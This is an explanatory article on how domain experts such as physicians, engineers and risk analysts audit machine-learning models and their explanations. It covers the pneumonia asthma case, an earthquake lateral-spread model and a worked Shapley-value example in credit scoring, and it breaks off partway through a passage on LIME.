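# Domain experts as auditors of AI model behaviour

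## Who domain experts are and what they are asked to check

A domain expert has training and practical experience in a field such as medicine, lending, engineering or social work. Organisations that bring a machine-learning model into such a field often ask a domain expert to check it. A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rules from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In an expert audit, the expert compares the model's outputs, its explanations or the patterns it has learned with what people in the field know. The expert does not need to know how the model works internally.

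An explanation is an account of why a model gave an output. A local explanation covers one case. For example, it might list the facts about a loan applicant that most affected their score. A global explanation covers the model as a whole.

A model can score well in tests by relying on a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but does not reflect what causes the outcome. Somebody who knows the field may notice such a pattern even when the test scores look fine. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image model that detects tennis rackets by looking for tennis players. Such a model would do well on photographs of matches but badly on photographs of a sports shop.

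### Expert judgement as the standard for explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations to learn who used explanations of models, and for what. Around twenty interviews were with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and they described what they would want from such tools. About thirty other people, at some twenty companies and non-profits, discussed explanations that organisations had already tried or deployed. The study appeared in January 2020, so it describes practice around 2019, before language models came into general use.

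Bhatt and colleagues sort the people with a stake in explanations into four groups. Executives want explainability because their organisation's AI principles call for it, though sometimes it was little more than a formality. Machine-learning engineers, the most common consumers of explanations, use them to debug their models. End users receive the model's output or make decisions with it. The fourth group, "other stakeholders", includes regulators and domain experts. The experts audit the model's behaviour and make sure it agrees with expert intuition.

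Although the study placed experts in a leftover category, they were the second most common audience for explanations, after engineers. The uses it lists involve loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. Organisations generally treated experts' judgement as the "implicit ground truth" for explanations. Ground truth is the machine-learning term for the correct answers used to score a model. Explanations often differed from experts' understanding of their field, partly because models had picked up spurious correlations, so some organisations had experts vet explanations before users saw them.

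This evidence shows what organisations did but doesn't establish that they were right to do it. It is also partly second-hand, because loan officers and moderators had little chance to say what they thought of the work. About a third of the people in the second set of interviews were executives, about half were research scientists or engineers, and the rest were professors.

For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they had evaluated explanations in a recent project. Of the methods the paper reports, comparison with expert knowledge was the most common, used by 15 people (44.1%). Only 11.8% had run a user study. An equal share to those who relied on experts said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty. The sample is small, and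 people who like explanation tools may have been more likely to answer, but the results suggest that practitioners still often use expert agreement in place of a test they don't have.

### One person, several roles

A loan officer belongs partly to two of the four groups. The officer is a domain expert because they know lending, and an end user because they decide on applications with the model's score on the screen.

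Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, trace the difficulty to role labels as such. A label like "end user" bundles what a person knows with what the person wants from the model, although the two can vary separately. A doctor and a patient may both consume the output of a diagnostic model, and they need quite different explanations of it. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe knowledge and needs independently:

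- **Knowledge** can be formal (theory from textbooks and long study), instrumental (skill in applying theory and using tools) or personal (lived experience, which people find hard to write down). Each kind can concern machine learning, the field the data come from, or the wider social setting.
- **Needs** run from long-term goals, such as trusting the model, through objectives, such as debugging it or contesting a decision, down to immediate tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable.

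Under this scheme, the loan officer has formal knowledge of credit rules, instrumental knowledge of the bank's systems, personal memories of borrowers who defaulted, and perhaps no knowledge of machine learning. The officer's needs change with the objective, even though this knowledge stays the same. In a review meeting, the objective is to improve the model, and the officer needs to see patterns across many applications. When the officer is talking to a refused customer, the objective is to justify a decision, and one understandable reason may be more useful than the whole pattern.

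Suresh and colleagues tried the scheme on 58 papers about interpretability and found that it described nearly all the people and needs in them, though a few aims, such as persuading the user, did not fit. This test of coverage does not show whether an organisation that plans its audits this way catches more errors. The scheme does make it easier to avoid choosing a reviewer by job title and then showing that person an explanation suited to somebody else's task.

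### Before launch, in use and afterwards

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) gives the most detailed account in this literature of how domain experts and data scientists work together. It draws on interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies, in fields including banking, healthcare and transport, and distinguishes model builders, model breakers and model consumers. Builders design and test the model. Breakers, who include domain experts, product managers and legal auditors, know enough about the field, the product or the law to find faults in the model. Consumers use its output. Hong and colleagues note that one person can hold several of these roles at once.

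Domain experts review a model before launch, check individual cases while it is in use, and watch for changes over time.

**Review before launch** can start before a model exists. One data scientist in finance described going through the list of available variables with business staff and asking which ones ought to matter. Later, builders and experts write test cases for which they know how the model should behave, and look for edge cases where it might not. A physician working on hospital mortality models said that the aim of debugging was to prevent "catastrophic misclassification", such as missing a critically ill patient, and that high accuracy did not guarantee this. Judging which errors are catastrophic takes medical knowledge. Risk analysts at lenders review credit models in a similar way, and *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) describes network analysts checking whether a classifier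 of internet traffic relies on meaningful or misleading characteristics of the traffic.

**Checking single cases** happens after launch. A person reviews a model's output, and can change it, before or while somebody acts on it. Engineers call this arrangement human-in-the-loop, and a decision that departs from the output is an override. The job is harder than reviewing historical cases with known outcomes because nobody knows the right answer yet. The reviewer is also at risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The physician in Hong and colleagues' study described a simple precaution in which a human always reads the case before the computer gives its recommendation.

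A reviewer also needs the knowledge and authority to disagree. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop with 33 participants from industry, law, policy and research. A healthcare participant said clinicians would feel comfortable vetoing a diagnostic model only if they knew how it worked and where it tended to fail, but that they sometimes had no time for the necessary training. Another participant described front-line government staff who could not override a prediction about a particular person and grew sceptical of the model's usefulness.

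**Watching for change over time** means looking at the stream of cases more than at any one case. The population a model serves may shift, a hospital may replace its equipment, or a data feed may break. Data scientists in Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues' first set of interviews worried about this drift and wanted alerts when new data moved away from the training data. Software can measure how far a variable has moved, but it often takes a domain expert to tell whether the movement reflects a real change in the world, a new way of recording the same thing, or a fault.

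In all three jobs, the expert usually needs someone else to change the model in response to an objection. Chen and colleagues separate feedback on particular cases ("this scan shows a tumour") from feedback on the field in general ("the model should ignore this variable"). In ordinary training, a data scientist chooses the model's parameters to minimise a loss, a number that totals its errors on a dataset. The data scientist can therefore act on feedback by changing the dataset, the loss, or the set of parameters the model may take. Suppose a public official objects that, other things being equal, a project serving more people should never have a lower chance of funding. The data scientist can add examples that show this, add a penalty to the loss whenever the model violates it, or allow only models that satisfy it. The official may have no easy way to tell whether the change reflects the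 original objection.

Hong and colleagues' evidence is skewed in the same way as the interviews on explanations. Seventeen of their 22 interviewees called themselves data scientists or machine-learning engineers, so the study's account of what domain experts contribute comes mostly from the people who received those contributions.

### Checking a prediction and checking its explanation

Domain experts may be asked to check a model's prediction or its explanation. In credit scoring, an expert checks the prediction by judging whether an applicant is a poor risk, and checks the explanation by judging whether the applicant's missed payments are a good reason for a low score. A model can make a correct prediction for an absurd reason, or give a sensible reason for a wrong prediction. The borrower's later repayment or default often shows whether the prediction was correct, but no later event shows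 whether the missed payments actually affected the score.

An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person, and its faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that human judgement of an explanation measures only plausibility. They reason that people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

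Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly drove a model's decision. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve. The highlights still don't show how the model reached its decisions, so better user performance doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, such as one shown to a judge weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

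Faithfulness tests examine the model rather than the reader's opinion of the explanation. One common test deletes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the ranking is suspect. These tests rely on assumptions too, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem because different tests can lead to different conclusions. Plausibility is easier to score. Researchers often measure it by how closely the words a model highlights match the words people marked, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes. For language models, which can write fluent explanations of their own answers, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training favours plausible explanations over faithful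 ones.

All this weakens the idea of expert judgement as ground truth for explanations. An expert can say with authority that a reason would be a bad one in the field, but cannot tell from experience in the field whether the model used that reason.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

Experts do much of their checking quickly, by intuition. A physician looks at a risk score and feels that it is wrong for this patient, based on patterns learned from experience. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, sets out when such intuition deserves trust. Kahneman came from a tradition concerned with the errors of intuitive judgement, and Klein from an opposing one concerned with the skill of people such as firefighters, but to their surprise they mostly agreed.

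Both accept the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory. The expert may be unable to name the cue. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Careful interviews identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. An organisation that accepts only objections with a stated reason would reject judgements like these.

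Kahneman and Klein hold that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid and clear feedback. Fire commanders and nurses often meet both conditions. People who pick individual stocks or forecast political events years ahead do not, however experienced they are.

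Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease himself. Many reviewers of models face a milder version of this problem. A loan officer who turns down an applicant, for example, never learns whether that person would have repaid.

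Confidence is a weak guide to whether an intuition is right. People feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is poor. Skill also varies between tasks within a single profession, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. For example, a financial auditor may be reliable on unpaid invoices but much less reliable on signs of fraud.

Loan approval is an awkward case for the practice that Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues found. Kahneman and Klein say algorithms should replace human judgement in this task, because few borrowers default and the cues are weak. An algorithm applies weak cues consistently. They also cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which statistical prediction beat clinicians in 63, tied in 65 and lost in 8. If that is right, a loan officer's feeling that an applicant will repay is weak evidence against a model's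 score. The officer may still be very good at noticing that an income figure cannot be right for the stated job, since Kahneman and Klein consider recognising anomalous cases a mark of real expertise. They also want people to keep monitoring any algorithm that replaces human judgement.

Domain experts are better placed to judge patients, fires and borrowers than to judge how a model works. A radiologist eventually learns whether a diagnosis was right, but rarely gets feedback on whether a highlighted region of a scan drove the model's output, and so has little opportunity to become skilled at judging this.

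### What a disagreement is worth

Even a skilled expert raises many false alarms when the model is usually right. In an invented example, a model produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong. The expert flags 35 of the errors and 95 of the 950 correct outputs.

| | Expert flags | Expert accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output wrong | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Output correct | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

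Suppose an expert reviews 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong, and flags 70% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones. Only 35 of the 130 flags, about 27%, point to real errors, because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one and even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. A flag is still informative, since it raises the chance of an error from 5% to 27%. An output the expert accepts has a less than 2% chance of being wrong.

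The number of errors that remain depends heavily on what the organisation does with the expert's flags. If each output is a yes or a no and the organisation overrides every flagged one, it corrects 35 errors but creates 95 new ones, and the total rises from 50 to 110. If somebody instead investigates the 130 flagged cases and gets each of them right, only the 15 errors that the expert missed remain.

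The balance depends on how often the model is wrong. With the same expert and 200 errors in 1,000 outputs, the flags would number 220 and 140 of them, or 64%, would be real. For this expert, automatic overrides start to reduce the total number of errors only once the model is wrong more than 12.5% of the time. (This counts all errors as equally costly. A missed infection may justify many false alarms.)

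An expert's objection may have several causes. The model may have relied on a spurious correlation, or the input may contain a mistake. If the expert objected to an explanation, the explanation method may be at fault. One data scientist told Hong and colleagues that LIME, a widely used method, gave very different results from one run to the next. The expert may also be wrong. Another interviewee spoke of clients' "superstition", meaning firm beliefs about their own business that were mostly true but sometimes folk wisdom.

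The 870 accepted outputs also need some attention, because they contain 15 errors that looked right to the expert. An organisation that investigates only disagreements will not find these errors. One way to estimate how many there are is to check a random sample of accepted outputs against the actual outcomes, if those become known.

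## Physicians and engineers correcting models they can read

In the mid-1990s, physicians and computer scientists in Pittsburgh trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, where care is much cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the project's larger dataset, which covers 14,199 adult inpatients from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of them died.

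One of the models was a rule learner, a program that derives if-then rules from past cases. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts high risk when systolic blood pressure is below 60. On one of the project's datasets, the program also produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die from pneumonia than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the asthma rule and a way to find and repair such faults.

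### A real pattern that was dangerous to use

Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so the rule looked absurd. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that when the team asked the project's doctors about it at their next meeting, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them as high-risk, often sending them straight to intensive care. This care worked so well that fewer of them died.

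The problem is confounding by treatment. Patients with a certain characteristic receive different care, the care changes the outcome, and the model attributes the change to the characteristic. Suppose, with invented figures, that pneumonia kills 20% of asthmatic patients who stay at home but only 6% of those who go straight to intensive care. If hospitals send all asthmatics to intensive care, their records will show a death rate of 6%, well below the 11% for patients in general. A model trained on these records will correctly predict that asthmatics seldom die. If a hospital then sends asthmatics home because the model rates their risk as low, 20% of them will die.

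Cooper and colleagues had stated the project's assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption fails for asthma patients, but the pattern of low risk in hospital would still be useful for other purposes. Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for future claims should want a model that includes it, because the insurer's customers will keep receiving the treatment.

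The 2015 paper presents the doctors' explanation as fact, while Caruana's 2017 account presents it as what the doctors thought had probably happened. Neither account gives figures for how quickly asthmatics reached care.

### Why the team did not use the neural network

The project's most accurate model was a neural network, which combines its inputs through hundreds or thousands of weights that nobody can read individually. On one dataset it had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each input a single weight.

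AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of patients who died that a model correctly flags against the share of survivors it wrongly flags, as the threshold for "high risk" moves from strict to lenient. The AUC equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who died higher than a randomly chosen survivor. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model can have a high AUC even if all its probabilities are too low.

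The team chose logistic regression anyway. Caruana and colleagues explain that the asthma problem was fixable, for example by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but the team was more worried about patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment and survived more often, the network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anybody could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

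They probably gave up less accuracy than the figures of 0.86 and 0.77 suggest. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports matching figures for a second dataset of 2,287 patients, in which the models predicted severe complications and some intensive care admissions as well as deaths. Logistic regression reached 0.83 on that dataset with half the training cases, and a rule-based model scored 0.85. On the larger dataset, the network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02.

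### Models made of curves

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model that was as accurate as a neural network but that a doctor could still read. They used a generalised additive model, or GAM:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, so its expected value, E[y], is the probability of death. The function g converts this probability, p, into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where separate contributions can be added. The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Each x is a fact about the patient, such as age, and each f is a curve, called a shape function, that shows how much each value of that fact adds to or subtracts from the log odds. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

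The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) converts a total score s to a probability. The baseline risk in the pneumonia data is about 10%, which corresponds to a score of −2.2. Adding one point to that score raises the risk to about 23%.

Some inputs matter in combination, so the model can also include pairwise terms, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a reader can view as heat maps. In the pneumonia model, the pairwise term for age and cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest cancer patients. The training program fits the single curves first, then ranks all the pairs by how well they account for the remaining error. The model uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 inputs.

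The program builds each curve by boosting. It starts from the baseline, fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors using only one input, and adds a fraction of that tree's output to the model. It then does the same with the next input, and may cycle through all the inputs thousands of times. The age curve is the sum of the trees that used age. Models built this way are now called explainable boosting machines.

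Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 of the 14,199 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. For comparison, the table includes random forests and LogitBoost, which are hard to read because they combine many decision trees.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GAM with pairwise terms | 0.858 |

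The differences are small, but on this dataset readability cost nothing in accuracy.

The curves are the model's actual calculation, so an expert who reads them does not have to wonder whether an explanation is faithful. This advantage weakens as models grow. A doctor could get through the pneumonia model's 56 terms in an afternoon. The same paper describes a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000 terms, where a dangerous curve could easily go unread. For that model, the paper shows only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients.

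### Reading and redrawing the curves

The new model also learned the asthma pattern, and its asthma graph shows lower risk for patients with the condition. An editor can remove the asthma term by setting it to zero, or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so removing one does not raise or lower predictions overall.

Caruana recommends keeping variables such as asthma in the data and then, after training, correcting what the model has learned from them. If a data scientist deleted asthma from the data and retrained the model, it could learn part of the same pattern from related inputs such as wheezing.

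The graphs for chest pain and chronic lung disease also show lower risk, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect these patients, too, get earlier and more aggressive care. The researchers would remove or edit both terms only if further investigation supported this explanation.

The heart-rate graph has a different fault. Risk is high for very slow and very fast heart rates, with a flat stretch in between. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, found that the model adds 0.22 points in the normal range, where one would expect the lowest risk. The dataset has no recorded rates between 38 and 125 because its compilers entered zero for the 91% of patients whose rate was normal or missing. The curve across the normal range therefore only connects the two dangerous extremes. A footnote in the 1997 study mentions this coding,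 but its effect became obvious only once people could see the curve.

The fault does no harm as long as hospitals keep entering normal heart rates as zero. If a hospital entered the real rates, the model would give patients with normal heart rates about 30% higher odds of dying than patients coded as zero. Chen, Tan and colleagues flattened the model's curve across the normal range, setting it at about the level of the zero-coded patients.

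Editing cannot repair every fault of this kind. In another hospital dataset, somebody had filled in missing values of a blood-oxygen measure with the average, 323.6. Doctors often skip this test for patients who seem well, so healthy patients with no measurement ended up at the same point on the curve as sick patients with a true value near 323, and no single height at that point is right for both groups.

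*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces GAM Changer, a tool that lets people flatten, smooth or drag parts of a curve and see the effect on accuracy. A physician and several researchers used it on the pneumonia model. They set the effect of asthma to zero, which gives asthmatics an average risk, though they acknowledged that the true risk might be higher. They also smoothed a sudden jump in risk between ages 86 and 87, and raised the risk for people over 100, whom the model had scored like people 30 years younger. This last change lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two more errors among the 5,000 patients they checked.

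Physicians also used the tool on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one place the risk curve wobbled as breathing rate rose. The physician chose a gentler correction than a straight line, the simplest repair, because a straight line might have erased a real signal. The curve had a plateau that matched children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who breathe fast but are unlikely to have sepsis.

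### Engineers correcting an earthquake model

*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) applies the approach to lateral spreading, in which shaking liquefies wet, loose soil and the ground slides sideways. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, and the ground spread at 3,055 of them. The model has five inputs: groundwater depth, peak ground acceleration (a measure of how hard the ground shook), elevation, slope and distance to the nearest river.

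They explain the scoring with a made-up model that has two inputs and a baseline of zero. The first input contributes −0.36, the second 0.13 and their pairwise term 0.25. The total is 0.02, and 1 / (1 + e⁻⁰·⁰²) gives a probability of 50.5%, so the model narrowly predicts that the event will happen. (The paper gives the total as −0.02 and the probability as 49.5%, a slip that reverses the prediction.)

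In the real model, the curve for groundwater depth was negative where water lay less than 0.7 metres below the surface, so the model scored these sites as safer. Engineers expect the opposite, because shallow groundwater leaves more of the soil saturated and able to liquefy. Only 21 training sites had such shallow water, and the ground had spread at just 2 of them. The model also gave a negative score to the combination of shallow water and strong shaking, and the ground had spread at only 2 of the 35 sites with that combination.

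Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, even with so few sites. About 42% of all the sites spread, and if the 21 sites were independent, the probability of 2 or fewer spreading would be about 1 in 700. They are not fully independent, however, because neighbouring sites often share the same soil. Hsiao and colleagues think an unmeasured factor such as soil type protected these places, and that the model used shallow water as a stand-in for it.

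The engineers edited the curves for groundwater depth, shaking and distance to the river. They left slope alone because it had little influence, and elevation because its physical meaning was unclear. For depth and shaking, they took 100 points along each curve, discarded those that contradicted physics, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the rest, which can only rise or only fall and levels off at both ends. The S-shape fitted distance to the river badly, so they drew a step by hand, because they reasoned that the ground either is close enough to a riverbank to slide towards it or isn't.

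For each pairwise term, they added the two edited curves and rescaled the result to the range of the original heat map. They then replaced only the cells that differed from this version by more than 40% of the range. For groundwater and shaking, this changed about 12% of the 900 cells.

Accuracy fell from 80% to 75% on the test sites and from 80% to 76% on a separate validation set, which the paper calls an acceptable trade-off of 4 to 5%. The fall in AUC, from 0.88 to 0.80, looks more serious. The edits corrected 56 errors on the test sites and introduced 109 new ones, 78 of them false alarms.

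One of the new errors is Site 2639, which lies 90 metres from the river, shook hard and did not spread. The original model classified it correctly, mainly because the pairwise term for distance and shaking contributed −3.7. After editing, the same term contributed +3.2 and the prediction was wrong. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model was right for the wrong physical reason. That seems plausible, but the edited model is not necessarily more useful. If the odd scores are a proxy for the local soil, they may keep giving better predictions in Christchurch as long as the relationship between soil and shaking stays the same.

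The case for the edit is also weaker than in the pneumonia example. The doctors could point to a specific mechanism, intensive care, which asthmatics would lose if they were sent home. The engineers are guessing about the soil, and predicting where the ground will spread does not change the soil.

### Why test accuracy cannot judge an edit

Developers usually compare two versions of a model on test cases they held back from training. This doesn't work for edits like these, however large the test set, because the test cases come from the same records and contain the same bias. In the invented asthma example, the asthmatics in the test set also went to intensive care, and about 6% of them died. A model that gives them a 6% risk will score better than one that gives them 20%, even though only the second is right about patients sent home.

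A correct edit may also leave the score unchanged. The pneumonia test set has no patients with a recorded heart rate in the normal range, so redrawing that part of the curve changes none of the model's predictions on that set. The score may fall because the expert mistakenly removed a true pattern. The five-point drop in the earthquake study could therefore have come from a good edit or a bad one.

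Accuracy on existing data still has some use as a warning. Wang and colleagues treat it as a secondary measure but display it during editing so that people notice accidental damage. A large drop shows that the model relied heavily on the pattern, which is a good reason to find out what the pattern is before deleting it.

Experts can delete true patterns. People who live past 100 may really be unusually resilient, as both Caruana and colleagues and Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The physician's group still raised the model's predicted risk for them because it feared depriving old people of care. Practitioners' knowledge is also incomplete, and some X-ray models use signals that radiologists do not see.

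Earlier treatment is an easy explanation to overuse, because most serious illnesses bring people to a doctor sooner, so it can account for almost any illness that appears to protect patients. Doctors also have little chance to learn from experience whether the explanation is true. If they admit nearly every asthmatic with pneumonia, they rarely find out what would have happened to one who went home. Their judgement therefore rests on knowledge of the disease, without the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition.

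People sometimes edit a model for reasons other than accuracy. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a loan model that gave slightly worse scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought the pattern made sense, because such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, and one explained that a model shouldn't "punish people with no debt". Repayment data could help estimate any losses from this choice, but couldn't prove it mistaken.

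### Evidence that could settle the matter

The most direct evidence on asthma would come from pneumonia patients who went home. Ambrosino and colleagues planned to check their model on data that included such patients. In *Validating hospital admission criteria for decision support in pneumonia*, Jones, Jones and colleagues (2014) ran a similar check on a set of admission criteria at seven emergency departments in Utah. They counted how many patients initially sent home died within 30 days or were admitted to hospital within seven.

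Data on patients treated at home have two weaknesses. Doctors send home the patients who look healthiest, so the asthmatics among them may be unusually mild cases. Bad outcomes are also rare. In the test portion of the Pittsburgh project's second dataset, doctors treated 280 patients at home and only five had a severe outcome, far too few to learn anything about asthma.

Treatment records would also help test the doctors' explanation. If early and intensive care explains the pattern, asthma's apparent benefit should shrink or reverse when researchers compare patients of similar severity who received the same care at the same speed. It should also be weaker in hospitals that do not give asthmatics priority. If the benefit stayed the same in all these comparisons, the doctors' explanation would be doubtful and the edit to the model would be hard to defend.

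An experiment would provide even stronger evidence. Cooper and colleagues noted in 1997 that randomly sending seriously ill people home would be unethical, so they proposed randomising which clinicians have the model's advice when deciding whom to admit. The advice would be shown to help if clinicians who had it sent more patients home than those who did not, and their patients did at least as well overall. To judge the asthma edit, researchers would also need to look at the asthmatic patients separately.

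The earthquake model is easier to test. Engineers could examine the soil at the 21 sites with shallow groundwater. If it resists liquefaction, they could add soil type as an input and retrain the model, and the groundwater curve should then take the expected shape without editing. If the soil is ordinary loose sand, the explanation fails and the engineers would have to look for another reason the ground held. They could also run both versions of the model on a different earthquake, where shallow water and strong shaking coincide with different soils. The original should do worse than the edited version there if it had only learned the peculiarities of Christchurch, but should still do better if the editing had removed a true pattern.

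## Risk analysts reviewing a credit model before launch

Many credit models combine hundreds of decision trees, so nobody can read them the way the Pittsburgh doctors could read a rule. Risk analysts at a lender have to review such a model through explanations that a separate program computes. Bhatt and colleagues describe this process at a company they call Organization A, which explains credit-risk models for financial institutions.

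Data scientists first train a model, mostly on tables of customer data, until it reaches the accuracy they want. Risk analysts then stress-test the model under difficult conditions, such as extreme inputs. Loan officers and other decision-makers review the outputs and decide whether to override any. Organization A generates explanations only after this review, so the decision-makers first judge the outputs without seeing the supposed reasons for them.

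Before launch, the risk analysts review the explanations to check that the model uses the same features a human would. A feature is one of the facts the model receives, such as income. The explanations give each feature's share of the decision as a percentage. In Bhatt and colleagues' illustration, an applicant's age accounts for 55% of the decision. Customer support staff could use these figures to explain a decision, although Organization A was not yet showing the explanations to applicants. It also planned to average the explanations over all applicants with the same outcome, such as refusal, to give analysts an overall view of the model.

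### Computing a Shapley value by hand

The percentages come from Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) explains that in credit scoring, the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. The version most people use for machine-learning models is called SHAP.

A hypothetical credit model predicts an average default risk of 10% across applicants. It predicts a 40% risk for one applicant with missed payments, a low income and a second phone number on file. The Shapley values divide the extra 30 percentage points among these three facts.

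The calculation requires the model's predictions from only some of the facts. To find the prediction from the missed payments alone, a program can take many other applicants, replace their missed payments with this applicant's, leave their other features unchanged and average the model's predictions. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Facts the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
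| Missed payments | 30% |
| Second phone number | 26% |
| Low income | 18% |
| Missed payments and second phone number | 32% |
| Missed payments and low income | 38% |
| Second phone number and low income | 34% |
| All three | 40% |

The effect of a fact depends on which other facts the model already has. The missed payments add 20 points if the model has no other facts, but only 6 if it already has the second phone number. The Shapley value accounts for this by averaging a fact's effect over every order in which the model could receive the facts, which means six orders for three facts.

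| Order | Missed payments | Second phone number | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, phone, income | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Payments, income, phone | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Phone, payments, income | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| Phone, income, payments | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| Income, payments, phone | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Income, phone, payments | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **13** | **9** | **8** |

In general, the Shapley value of feature i in a model with n features is:

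φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's prediction given only those features. The fraction with the factorials is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so a model with 20 features has more than a million. Programs therefore often estimate the values from a sample of the sets.

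The three values add up to 30, the full difference between this applicant's risk and the average. This property is called completeness. Bhatt and colleagues list it as the criterion organisations used to evaluate explanations meant for domain experts. It is a weak test, because exact Shapley values always add up this way, however bad the model is.

### What an analyst would question

In Organization A's format, missed payments account for 43% of the extra risk, the second phone number for 30% and low income for 27%. A risk analyst would expect missed payments to contribute most, but would probably ask why the second phone number contributes more than low income.

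Suppose the analyst has worked with the bank's debt collectors and knows that they add a second phone number to a customer's file when chasing late payments. In the old records, the second number is often a result of the default that the model is supposed to predict, whereas a new applicant who lists two numbers has done nothing risky.

Testing the model on other past customers would not reveal this fault, because the collectors added numbers to their files too. The bank would need the files as they stood on the day each customer applied. After launch, the model's errors would show up in repayment data, but that could take months or years.

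The fault hardly matters for this applicant, since the model would predict a 38% risk without the second phone number. It matters much more for applicants with no other warning signs. When the second phone number is the model's only input, it raises the predicted risk from 10% to 26%. The analyst should therefore ask to see more cases before deciding how serious the problem is.

### Explanations that change from one run to the next

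Organization A also compared Shapley values with other methods, including LIME, and found that LIME gave counterintuitive explanations. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. It uses the weights in that formula as the explanation.

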